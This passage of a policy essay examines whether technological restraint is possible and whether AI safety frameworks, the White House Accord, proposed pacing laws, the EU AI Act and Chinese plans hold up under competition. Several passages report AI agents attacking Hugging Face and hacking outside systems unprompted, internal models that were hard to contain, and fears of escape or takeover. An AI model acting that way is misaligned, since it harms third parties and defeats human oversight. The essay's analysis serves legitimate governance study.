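The last two steps require AI and robots far more capable than today's, while the two in the middle could happen gradually and unevenly. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking them through labour's share of income, the share of large corporate decisions that AI makes, and the role of AI in courts and security forces. Governments publish figures for labour's share and their own sources of revenue, but nobody publishes how many soldiers would refuse an illegal order or how many soldiers' jobs a machine could do.

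## Whether societies have refused or redirected useful technologies

Nobody has yet built machines that could replace most workers, soldiers and officials, so societies could in principle decide not to build them. Barnett and colleagues, who founded the automation start-up Mechanize, think societies don't have that choice.

They argue that inventors often come up with the same thing at the same time, that societies with no contact developed similar technologies, and that bans on very useful technologies have failed. They conclude that governments can delay or regulate a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, but can't forgo it. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize, so they gain if talented people believe that refusing to help would make no difference, which is a good reason to check each premise.

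### How often people invent the same thing

In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of making aluminium. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. These cases show that simultaneous invention happens, but not how common it is.

For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter took about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and looked for other people who had worked on each. In 105 cases, someone else had at least described a workable version or made a serious attempt. In 72 cases, or 38 percent, more than one effort succeeded or nearly did. That rate is high, but well short of the claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost all significant new technologies have two or more independent inventors.

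The rate is far lower for ordinary ideas. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies suggesting that a scientist has a 2 to 3 percent chance of being beaten to a given result. Only about 0.02 percent of successful American patent applications led to a formal dispute over who invented something first. If someone else has a 2.5 percent chance each year of independently discovering and publishing an abandoned idea, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 60 percent. At 10 percent a year, which Clancy thinks possible for important ideas, that chance falls to 12 percent.

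The two sets of figures are compatible because important problems attract more people. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of science and technology is fairly robust but the positions of its branches and twigs are not. Research also diverges when communities lose touch. During the First World War, scientists' citations of work from the enemy side fell by 85 percent relative to earlier work, and the two sides' papers grew less alike in subject each year. After the Cold War, a Harvard mathematician who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

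Societies would probably have developed language models sooner or later. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power for a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. But the date depended on earlier choices. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, notes that early funding and hardware favoured a different approach to AI and may have delayed neural networks by decades.

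Simultaneous invention is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable, but much weaker evidence about what different societies would do, because the rival inventors usually lived in similar ones. Hall and Héroult knew the same chemistry, had access to electric generators and could expect to profit from cheap aluminium. Héroult would still have found the process if Hall had given up, but that doesn't show what a society with different laws or aims would have done.

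Societies can also use the same technology in different ways. From 1893, subscribers in Budapest used the telephone to listen to news and music, much as people later used radio. Elsewhere, most customers used it to talk to each other.

### Societies that developed apart

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the peoples of the Americas had developed separately from Europeans for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list what the Aztecs and the Spanish still had in common, including irrigation, rectangular street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

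The similarities are striking, but they come from only about two independent cases, because the Spanish represent much of Europe and Asia and the Aztecs much of the Americas. Spain, for instance, got the number zero from India by way of Arab mathematicians.

Societies also differed greatly in how they used technology. Drago points out that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but did not use carts. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull them. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo on the animals' backs. This reply is only partly convincing, since a cart is not much use on a steep mountain path.

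Maas's *Technically Lost* gives a better example. People in the medieval Middle East had wheels and oxen, yet wheeled transport disappeared from the region for over a thousand years. Historians usually explain this by the camel, which was cheaper to keep and didn't need a road. This fits the idea that economic incentives guide technology, but contradicts the idea that they lead everyone to the same solution. The region also had a printing industry that used tin plates between the 9th and 14th centuries, which later generations forgot so completely that scholars rediscovered it only recently.

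Maas has collected many such divergences. Cahokia, a large settlement near present-day St Louis, had a complex hierarchy but no writing. Pacific navigators used charts made of sticks. People who believe in a single path often reply that these were not proper technological civilisations. In *No True Scotland*, Maas considers the usual criteria, such as monumental building, military resilience or a contribution to the industrial revolution, and finds that none separates the relevant societies from the irrelevant ones.

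Maas is right that nobody should dismiss awkward cases by definition, but their age still matters because Cahokia never had to compete with a state that had writing. Selection by military and economic competition, as Dafoe describes it, had little chance to act there, whereas AI companies can copy each other within months. The old cases show that many different arrangements can work, but not how many could survive next to each other.

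### Decisive moments

Another reply to Barnett and colleagues is that history depends on a few people and moments. On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning systems reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Vasili Arkhipov opposed launching a nuclear torpedo from a Soviet submarine while American ships were dropping depth charges around it. A nuclear war might have followed if either man had decided differently, so the course of civilisation can't already have been fixed.

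This argument refutes the essay's most sweeping sentences, but it is weaker against the claim about which technologies people build, because nuclear weapons existed both before and after these crises. Small accidents also don't always make histories diverge. If every country has the same reason to want a technology, a setback in one may only mean that another develops it first. Petrov's case is a reason to care who is in charge of a dangerous system, even if somebody was bound to build it.

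### Building the alternative first

Drago's main reply is that differential technological development, or working on some technologies ahead of others, has succeeded before and can again. For example, tools for attacking computers do not have to be invented before tools for defending them.

Solar power is Drago's best example. Solar panels could not compete with coal for decades, but governments and investors paid for them anyway, and they became cheap partly because manufacturers made so many. Engineers describe this with a learning curve, on which the cost falls by a constant fraction each time cumulative production doubles:

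cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)ⁿ

Suppose a new source of electricity costs $400 per megawatt-hour, coal costs $60, and the new source's cost falls 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production. The new source costs $67 after eight doublings and $54 after nine, so cumulative production must grow roughly 500-fold before it is cheaper than coal. Few private buyers would pay for the early doublings, since later buyers get most of the benefit, but a government can. After that, private buyers will choose the new source because it is cheaper.

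Public spending changed these incentives, which refutes the view that incentives are fixed. But Drago exaggerates the result by writing that renewables are close to half of total electricity production. They are close to half of the world's generating capacity, but they produced only about a third of its electricity in 2024, and much of that third came from hydroelectric dams.

The comparison between solar power and AI also has a weakness. Electricity from a solar panel is identical to electricity from coal, so customers gave up very little by switching. Drago wants AI that assists workers to outcompete AI that replaces them, but a worker's time does not get cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production. If a lawyer who earns $80 an hour needs 15 minutes to check a contract with AI help, the job costs at least $20 even if the AI is free. An agent that does the job alone for $5 is cheaper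 unless its mistakes cost more than $15 per contract on average. A learning curve alone therefore won't keep assistance competitive once agents are reliable.

Drago expects workers threatened by automation to create a large market for tools that keep them employable, but admits that this market would shrink if too many had already lost their wages. Drago's company, Workshop Labs, is developing AI models aligned to individual users, so Drago also has a commercial interest in the timing.

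Drago overreaches in some other arguments. The Moon landings did accelerate technology, but the United States funded them because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union, so they are an odd example of escaping competitive pressure. Drago also argues that people who truly believed in inevitability would not need to recruit anyone. But someone can consistently try to hasten something they consider inevitable, and Barnett and colleagues say openly that they want to hasten automation.

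### Seven modern cases

The remaining premise is that bans fail when a technology is useful enough. Barnett and colleagues cite Britain's attempt to stop exports of industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated, and Catholic monarchies' attempts to control printing. The printing example supports the premise only in part, because censorship and persecution together did keep Protestantism weak in Spain and Italy. More recent cases allow a better test.

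| Technology | Advantage, and how soon | Substitutes | How easily others see a breach | Whether restraint held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small, and decades away | Other fertility treatments for most parents | With difficulty, though a DNA test could confirm one | Yes, so far |
| Nuclear power | Large for some countries, over decades | Coal, gas, hydroelectric dams, later wind and solar | Very easily | In Italy and Germany, but not in France |
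| Nuclear weapons | Very large, almost immediate | An ally's protection, for some states | Easily after a test, less so before | Not among the great powers, but most programmes ended |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain, and hard to control in battle | Nuclear and conventional weapons | With great difficulty, since vaccine laboratories look similar | Partly: the Soviet Union cheated on a large scale |
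| Strong encryption (export controls) | Large and immediate for online business | Few | Hardly at all once the software is online | No, after some delay |
| Supersonic airliners | A few hours saved on each long flight, immediately | Ordinary jets | Impossible to miss, because of the sonic boom | Mostly, though high costs did much of the work |
| Solar power | Small until costs fell, then large | Fossil fuels, nuclear power | Does not apply | Governments promoted it instead of restraining it |

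Barnett and colleagues anticipate the first two cases. They say that nuclear power was easy to restrict because other fuels could replace it, and that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge. Both points are fair, but they greatly narrow the essay's opening claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in the same order whatever people choose. By the end, the claim covers only technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago calls this narrower claim unfalsifiable, since one can always decide afterwards that a technology nobody developed was not decisive.

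The narrower claim is testable if one judges the advantage by what people expected at the time. Nuclear weapons are then the hardest case, and the result is mixed. Barnett and colleagues stress that many countries built them. Maas counts between 31 and 38 countries that pursued or considered a nuclear weapons programme, most of which abandoned it. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Nobody prevented the invention of nuclear weapons, but governments greatly limited how many states acquired them, and no state has used them in war since 1945.

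Encryption fits the essay's argument better. In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have given officials a way to read protected messages. Both policies failed as people copied encryption software over the internet. But for several years before that, the export controls led American companies to sell deliberately weakened versions of their products abroad.

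Refusal can be hard to tell from commercial failure, as with the Concorde. Brewminate attributes the aircraft's retirement in 2003 to high costs, noise restrictions, limited range and the crash of 2000. The noise restrictions closed many overland routes and made each aircraft harder to pay for, but airlines might have lost interest even without them.

### What made restraint possible

The research group AI Impacts has looked for "resisted technological temptations", cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarizes the lessons.

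Geoengineering by reflecting sunlight to cool the planet might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, but opposition from scientists and campaigners has stopped even small experiments. Researchers did not run a challenge trial for Covid-19 until after regulators had approved several vaccines, though an earlier trial might have saved many thousands of lives.

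AI Impacts attributes much of this restraint to social norms backed by enforceable rules. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would risk its survival as well as a fine. Regulators also have more reason to block a technology than to approve it, since people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. Opponents can cite accidents such as Fukushima for decades. A small scientific community can enforce a taboo while a field is young, but the taboo can be fragile. After one prominent scientist broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

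Restraint can also reinforce itself. Solar power became cheaper as more of it was built, but when countries stopped building nuclear plants, engineers stopped learning how to build them cheaply, and the high cost then became a reason not to build more.

The main weakness of these cases, which AI Impacts acknowledges, is that it is unclear who would have received the gains. Pfizer could not have collected most of the value of ending the pandemic a month earlier, and a country that cooled the planet would share the benefits with every other country. Any one decision-maker may have stood to gain only a hundredth of the estimated total. That helps explain why restraint was possible, and it makes these cases poor guides to technologies whose users keep the gains.

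The cases suggest that restraint works best when forgoing a technology doesn't give rivals an advantage, a substitute works nearly as well, and others can detect a breach. Restraint can still work when one of these conditions is poorly met. Biological weapons are easy to hide, but most governments had little use for them. Nuclear weapons are extremely useful, but making them requires rare materials and large facilities.

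### Three uses of AI

Mass face recognition meets these conditions fairly well in democracies. A city that does without it does not lose territory or customers to the next city, and police have other ways to find suspects. Residents can see the cameras but not whether software is searching the footage, so a ban depends on audits or on courts that ask how police identified a defendant. These conditions favour local limits on use, which a rise in crime can quickly undo, as it did in New Orleans. The conditions are much less favourable to limits where the government fears its own citizens, because it sees them as a rival and nobody can audit its police.

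Autonomous weapons are much harder to restrict. An enemy can jam the radio link to a remotely piloted drone, but a drone that chooses its own targets may keep working. That advantage is immediate, so armies at war have a strong reason to use such drones. Inspectors would also struggle to spot a breach, because a software update can let a drone that needed human approval attack without it. A limit on particular weapons that people can recognise from the outside would have a better chance of working than a rule about whether a human or the drone decides to attack.

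Agents that replace workers resemble strong encryption more than nuclear power, because the employer keeps most of the savings, competitors have to match its prices, and the software is easy to copy. Assistants are a reasonable substitute for these agents now but may not remain one. Outsiders can't easily see whether a person or an agent wrote a report, but they can check that a human doctor signed a prescription or a human judge heard a case. Restraint could therefore last in licensed professions but fail in ordinary office work, even if the public disliked automation equally in both.

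AI in general also lacks several features that made past technologies easier to restrain. Maas notes that states more easily abandoned projects that were long and uncertain and yielded no profitable products along the way, whereas AI companies have something to sell at every stage. Outsiders also struggle to tell what a data centre is doing. AI Impacts warns that partial success in restraining AI might not be enough. Two nuclear plants are perhaps twice as risky as one, so building fewer reduces the risk, but a single sufficiently powerful AI system could endanger everyone.

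### How the choice of cases can mislead

Technologies that nobody built are easy to forget. Few people remember that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread "death dust", or that the Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet. Suppose societies could have developed 1,000 tempting technologies and refused 200. If historians know about all 800 that societies developed but only 30 percent of the refusals, they will count 60 refusals among 860 cases and estimate the refusal rate at 7 percent instead of 20 percent.

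Maas had gathered about 160 candidate cases of refusal at one point, and AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* found its cases through brainstorming, asking around and reading. Such lists show that restraint happens, but not how often, because nobody counted the tempting technologies that people went on to pursue. The lists also tend to include projects that would have failed anyway. Maas warns that the reasons for a refusal are often hard to establish, and that some cancellations came from bureaucratic infighting rather than concern about risk.

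Individual entries can also be wrong. Maas lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, but villagers there kept using guns as farm tools. Potter's sample is biased too, because it contains only inventions that became famous, and those are the most likely to have had several people working on them.

The seven cases in the table are also a hand-picked sample, and their features overlap. Strong encryption was useful, hard to replace and easy to hide, so we can't tell from its history which of these made the controls fail. The human cloning case is also unfinished. Scientists first cloned a mammal from an adult cell in 1996, and the thirty years since then show that people can leave a feasible technology alone when it offers them little. So far, they don't show what people would do if a rival country started to benefit from it.

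## Whether pledges, agreements and laws hold under competition

Companies have published safety pledges, the White House has obtained a joint commitment from six of them, and legislators have begun to write binding rules. Some of these measures reduce what a company gains by hurrying, while others rely on the company to give up that gain voluntarily.

Experts seem to expect such measures to help a good deal. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. It used the Delphi method, so the experts answered anonymously and revised their ratings after reading each other's ratings and reasons. One risk was competitive dynamics, meaning that developers or states rush AI systems out for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe ones. Its average severity rating was 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous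 AI capabilities for the highest. The experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as before, and a 5 to 10 percent chance with "pragmatic mitigations" in place. With the same mitigations, the estimate for centralised power stayed above 10 percent.

These figures are averages of opinion, and they combine very different events because the study counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. The more important limitation is that the second scenario assumes someone has put the mitigations in place, which may depend on competition.

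### Safety frameworks and what rivals do

In a safety framework, a company sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and which safeguards it will require. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, who note that most such measures remain voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind began with fairly firm promises and later made some of them depend on what their competitors do.

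| Company | First version | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: stop developing a model whose risk remains "critical" despite safeguards | April 2025: may relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause if safeguards are not ready, except in an extreme emergency | October 2024: might lower safeguards if a rival is already creating serious risk. February 2026: no general promise to pause alone |
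| Google DeepMind | May 2024: hold back a model, or add other protections, if it becomes dangerous before safeguards are ready | February 2025: following the framework may depend on what other developers do |

When OpenAI announced its revised framework, it said that if a rival released such a system, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's version was "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, it argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace.

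There is a reasonable argument for these clauses. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make biological weapons, withholding a second one protects few people, because an attacker can use the first. But the argument is much weaker for the danger that an AI system escapes human control. If two systems each have an independent 5 percent chance of escaping, running both raises the risk from 5 percent to almost 10. The clauses could also gradually lower standards, since one company's relaxation may become the next company's reason to relax. OpenAI's promise to remain more careful than its rival slows this process, but if the rival is very careless, OpenAI could still relax its standards a lot.

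Three companies with different leaders wrote these exceptions within about six months of each other. Structural pressure would produce this pattern, although the companies also read and copy each other's frameworks. A conditional promise can still be useful, because a company that says it will be as careful as its rivals gives those that would rather not race some reason to be careful.

Anthropic has still accepted some delay voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the company now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. Anthropic may have been able to wait because it was ahead, but the delays still show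 that competition had not removed all of its freedom to slow down.

Promises about releases can also leave much of the danger unaddressed. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. An unreleased model can still escape, and it can speed up the development of its successors, so a company could keep a promise not to release a dangerous model while competing as hard as ever.

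### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They agreed on four layers of control for the most capable models:

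1. The company monitors each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure that it does not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). Companies can also apparently choose their own evaluators and don't have to publish the findings (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. Representative Ro Khanna wants auditors to report to a federal agency instead.

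The Accord does not limit how fast companies can develop AI, so Gan concluded that it would not slow the race. A company could comply with all four layers and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed.

The Accord might still make warnings harder to ignore. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A director or auditor who heard such warnings directly could demand an answer. But OpenAI's board had had a safety committee since 2024, so a committee only helps if it hears the warnings and is willing to delay a profitable project.

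Public promises can also gain some legal force. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company that falsely told investors it used independent auditors could face lawsuits. That risk gives companies a reason to keep such promises or to word them vaguely.

In August the leading companies agreed to let the government review their most advanced models, but the administration did not plan to publish the terms, according to Fortune (2026). This secrecy weakens the agreement because outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its side.

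### Proposals to slow everyone down

In July, employees of AI companies had made a more ambitious request in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of AI development. More than 1,300 computer scientists had signed it by late September, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The letter's emphasis on tools is sensible, because governments and companies are unlikely to accept a limit if they cannot check whether their rivals obey it.

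Dario Amodei took up the same phrase in September. One of his reasons was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

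In November, Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles, which Stanton describes in detail:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
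- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Testing and inspection discourage carelessness, but a company that passes its tests still gains by arriving first. The waiting period and the limit on pace reduce that gain directly. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter as long. The difference roughly indicates how much more delay a company will accept when its competitors must accept it too, though Anthropic may simply have chosen a short period to start with.

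Amodei argued for a law on the grounds that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called on the same day for strict limits. That fits the prediction by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that companies in a race would prefer a limit on all of them.

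David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also suggested that the companies might want to block new competitors. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that Sacks had earlier suggested an Anthropic researcher's public resignation over AI risk was "orchestrated". The capture objection does not depend on that accusation, and the companies do have a financial interest. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while describing a potential market of $30 trillion.

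The objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Suppose testing and inspection cost $50 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 25 percent for one that earns $200 million. Legislators could reduce this problem by exempting companies whose models are well behind the most advanced ones. A waiting period mostly burdens the company with the strongest new model and gives the others time to catch up. A limit on the whole industry's pace is harder to judge, because it could preserve the companies' current ranking if each had to advance at the same rate.

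The proposal also faces ordinary political obstacles. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so some Republicans would have to vote for it.

### When mutual restraint can last

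Companies might hold back without a law if each had good reason to expect the others to do so. Fudenberg and Koh model this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two companies each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change their speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than full-speed AI development. When the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

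Pacing means that the leading AI advances no faster than safety knowledge. Two companies that are level with each other and with safety knowledge would both do better by pacing than by racing if:

yearly risk from racing ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full-speed AI development, α is how much a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is how much its rival's progress lowers them. Suppose profits grow by 20 percent a year when both companies advance at full speed, and safety progress is half as fast. If both slow to the pace of safety progress, profits grow by only 10 percent a year, so the companies prefer this to racing only if racing carries a disaster risk of at least 10 percent a year.

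That is a very high threshold for anyone who might die in the disaster. At a risk of 5 percent a year, the companies in this example would prefer to race even if they could coordinate perfectly, and the chance of disaster within ten years would be about 40 percent. In the model, companies count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if companies also cared about the public's losses. But if real companies behave roughly as the model assumes, agreements between them will be much weaker than the public would want.

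Two companies may race even when both would gain from restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find a middle range of risk in which either racing or pacing can persist, depending on what each company expects the other to do. In that range, a public commitment might help by changing those expectations, even without a penalty for breaking it. At higher levels of risk, where racing by both is no longer an equilibrium, the leader can pause until safety knowledge or the rival catches up. Faster safety research makes pacing more likely, but racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research almost keeps up with full-speed development.

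An AI that is already more capable than people know how to make safe stays dangerous during a pause until safety knowledge catches up. An agreement to pause therefore achieves less if it begins late.

Restraint also depends on how quickly a company notices that its rival has broken an agreement, so hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. In an invented example, two companies each earn $10 million a month while both hold back. If one secretly races, it earns $14 million a month until its rival finds out, and then both race and earn less. Each company values next month's profit 5 or 10 percent less than this month's.

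| Monthly profit once both race | Cheating pays if detection takes longer than (5% discount) | Cheating pays if detection takes longer than (10% discount) |
|---|---|---|
| $6 million | 13.5 months | 6.6 months |
| $9 million | 4.4 months | 2.1 months |

Patient companies that have a lot to lose from a renewed race can sustain an agreement even if cheating takes a year to detect, but impatient companies with little to lose need to detect it within weeks. A fine can make up for slow detection. If detection takes 18 months, the discount rate is 5 percent and a race would leave each company with $6 million a month, a fine of $42 million is enough to make cheating unprofitable. Without a law, the only punishment is to resume racing, which also endangers the company that imposes it.

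In another 2026 paper, Fudenberg and Koh study how the speed of monitoring and companies' beliefs about each other's rationality affect a race in which stopping is irreversible. Both factors matter in real negotiations because a threat to resume racing will not deter a rival who expects to avoid detection or who would race whatever the consequences.

Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay, because they would see a training run before its results reached the market. Amodei describes them as the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. They would help competitors trust each other only if somebody outside the company received their reports. Competition law also restricts agreements between rival companies on how fast to develop their products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

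Countries have even fewer ways to check on each other. In September the White House took steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but only if the other reports honestly. Amodei would combine a domestic limit on the pace of AI development with controls on chips and on remote access to data centres, so that China could not use the delay to catch up. Those controls might make a domestic limit easier for Americans to accept, but they could make the Chinese government less willing to cooperate.

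### European bans and postponed duties

The European Union has the most extensive binding law on AI. Its AI Act applies to companies that sell AI in the EU wherever they are based, so a European company that obeys it doesn't lose European customers to a foreign one that ignores it. Since February 2025 the Act has banned several biometric uses, including building databases of faces from images collected indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras and, in most cases, inferring workers' or pupils' emotions. The largest fine for a banned use is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €700 million, far more than most banned products could earn.

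In December 2026 the EU began applying another ban, this one on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The ban, described in the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The EU added it through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July.

The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who receives public benefits. Companies' duties include testing and documenting these systems. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (2026), the new deadline is 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems. The original deadlines were August 2027 and August 2026, so the delays are 12 and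 16 months.

Competition explains part of the delay. Large European companies had campaigned for a pause, and the Commission said its proposals would reduce costs and make Europe more competitive. But European standards bodies had also failed to finish the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow, and some countries had not appointed authorities to enforce the rules. The missing standards were a good reason for some delay, since even a government with no foreign rivals might have hesitated to impose duties that companies did not know how to meet. Competition probably made officials more willing to grant a long delay.

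The contrast with the nudification ban suggests that competition weakens some laws much more than others. Few governments fear falling behind in fake nude images, and an honest software company loses nothing when a rival has to stop selling them. The duties for high-risk systems impose costs on thousands of ordinary businesses, which can argue that American or Chinese competitors don't pay them at home. What happens to a government's expensive rules is therefore a better measure of how well it resists competition than the number of rules it passes.

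State demand for surveillance also limits the European bans. Police may use live face recognition in public places for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime, if national law allows it. Searching recorded video for a face is classed as high-risk rather than banned, so the postponement also delays many of the safeguards for that use. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It gives companies a strong reason to avoid certain products, but leaves governments considerable freedom in what they buy.

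### China's plans

China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It also considered the possibility that an explosion in AI's intelligence could threaten human survival.

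These statements count against the claim that China would race whatever the United States did, but they are weaker evidence than a law would be. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a general AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023, but China has since mostly regulated particular uses. Rules from that year require companies to register many chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public, and require the chatbots' output to respect the Communist Party's political values. The rules do not cover models that a company develops and uses only internally, and much of the danger from a race may come from those models.

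The Chinese government has its own reasons to restrain AI companies, since the Communist Party would also lose control of a model that escaped its developer. It has much less reason to restrain its own surveillance, and a safety law could leave police demand for surveillance unchanged. But Chinese and American interests in preventing a loss of control may be close enough for each country's rules to support the other's. If China required companies to assess risks before using powerful models internally, American legislators could answer the objection that a similar American rule would only help China.
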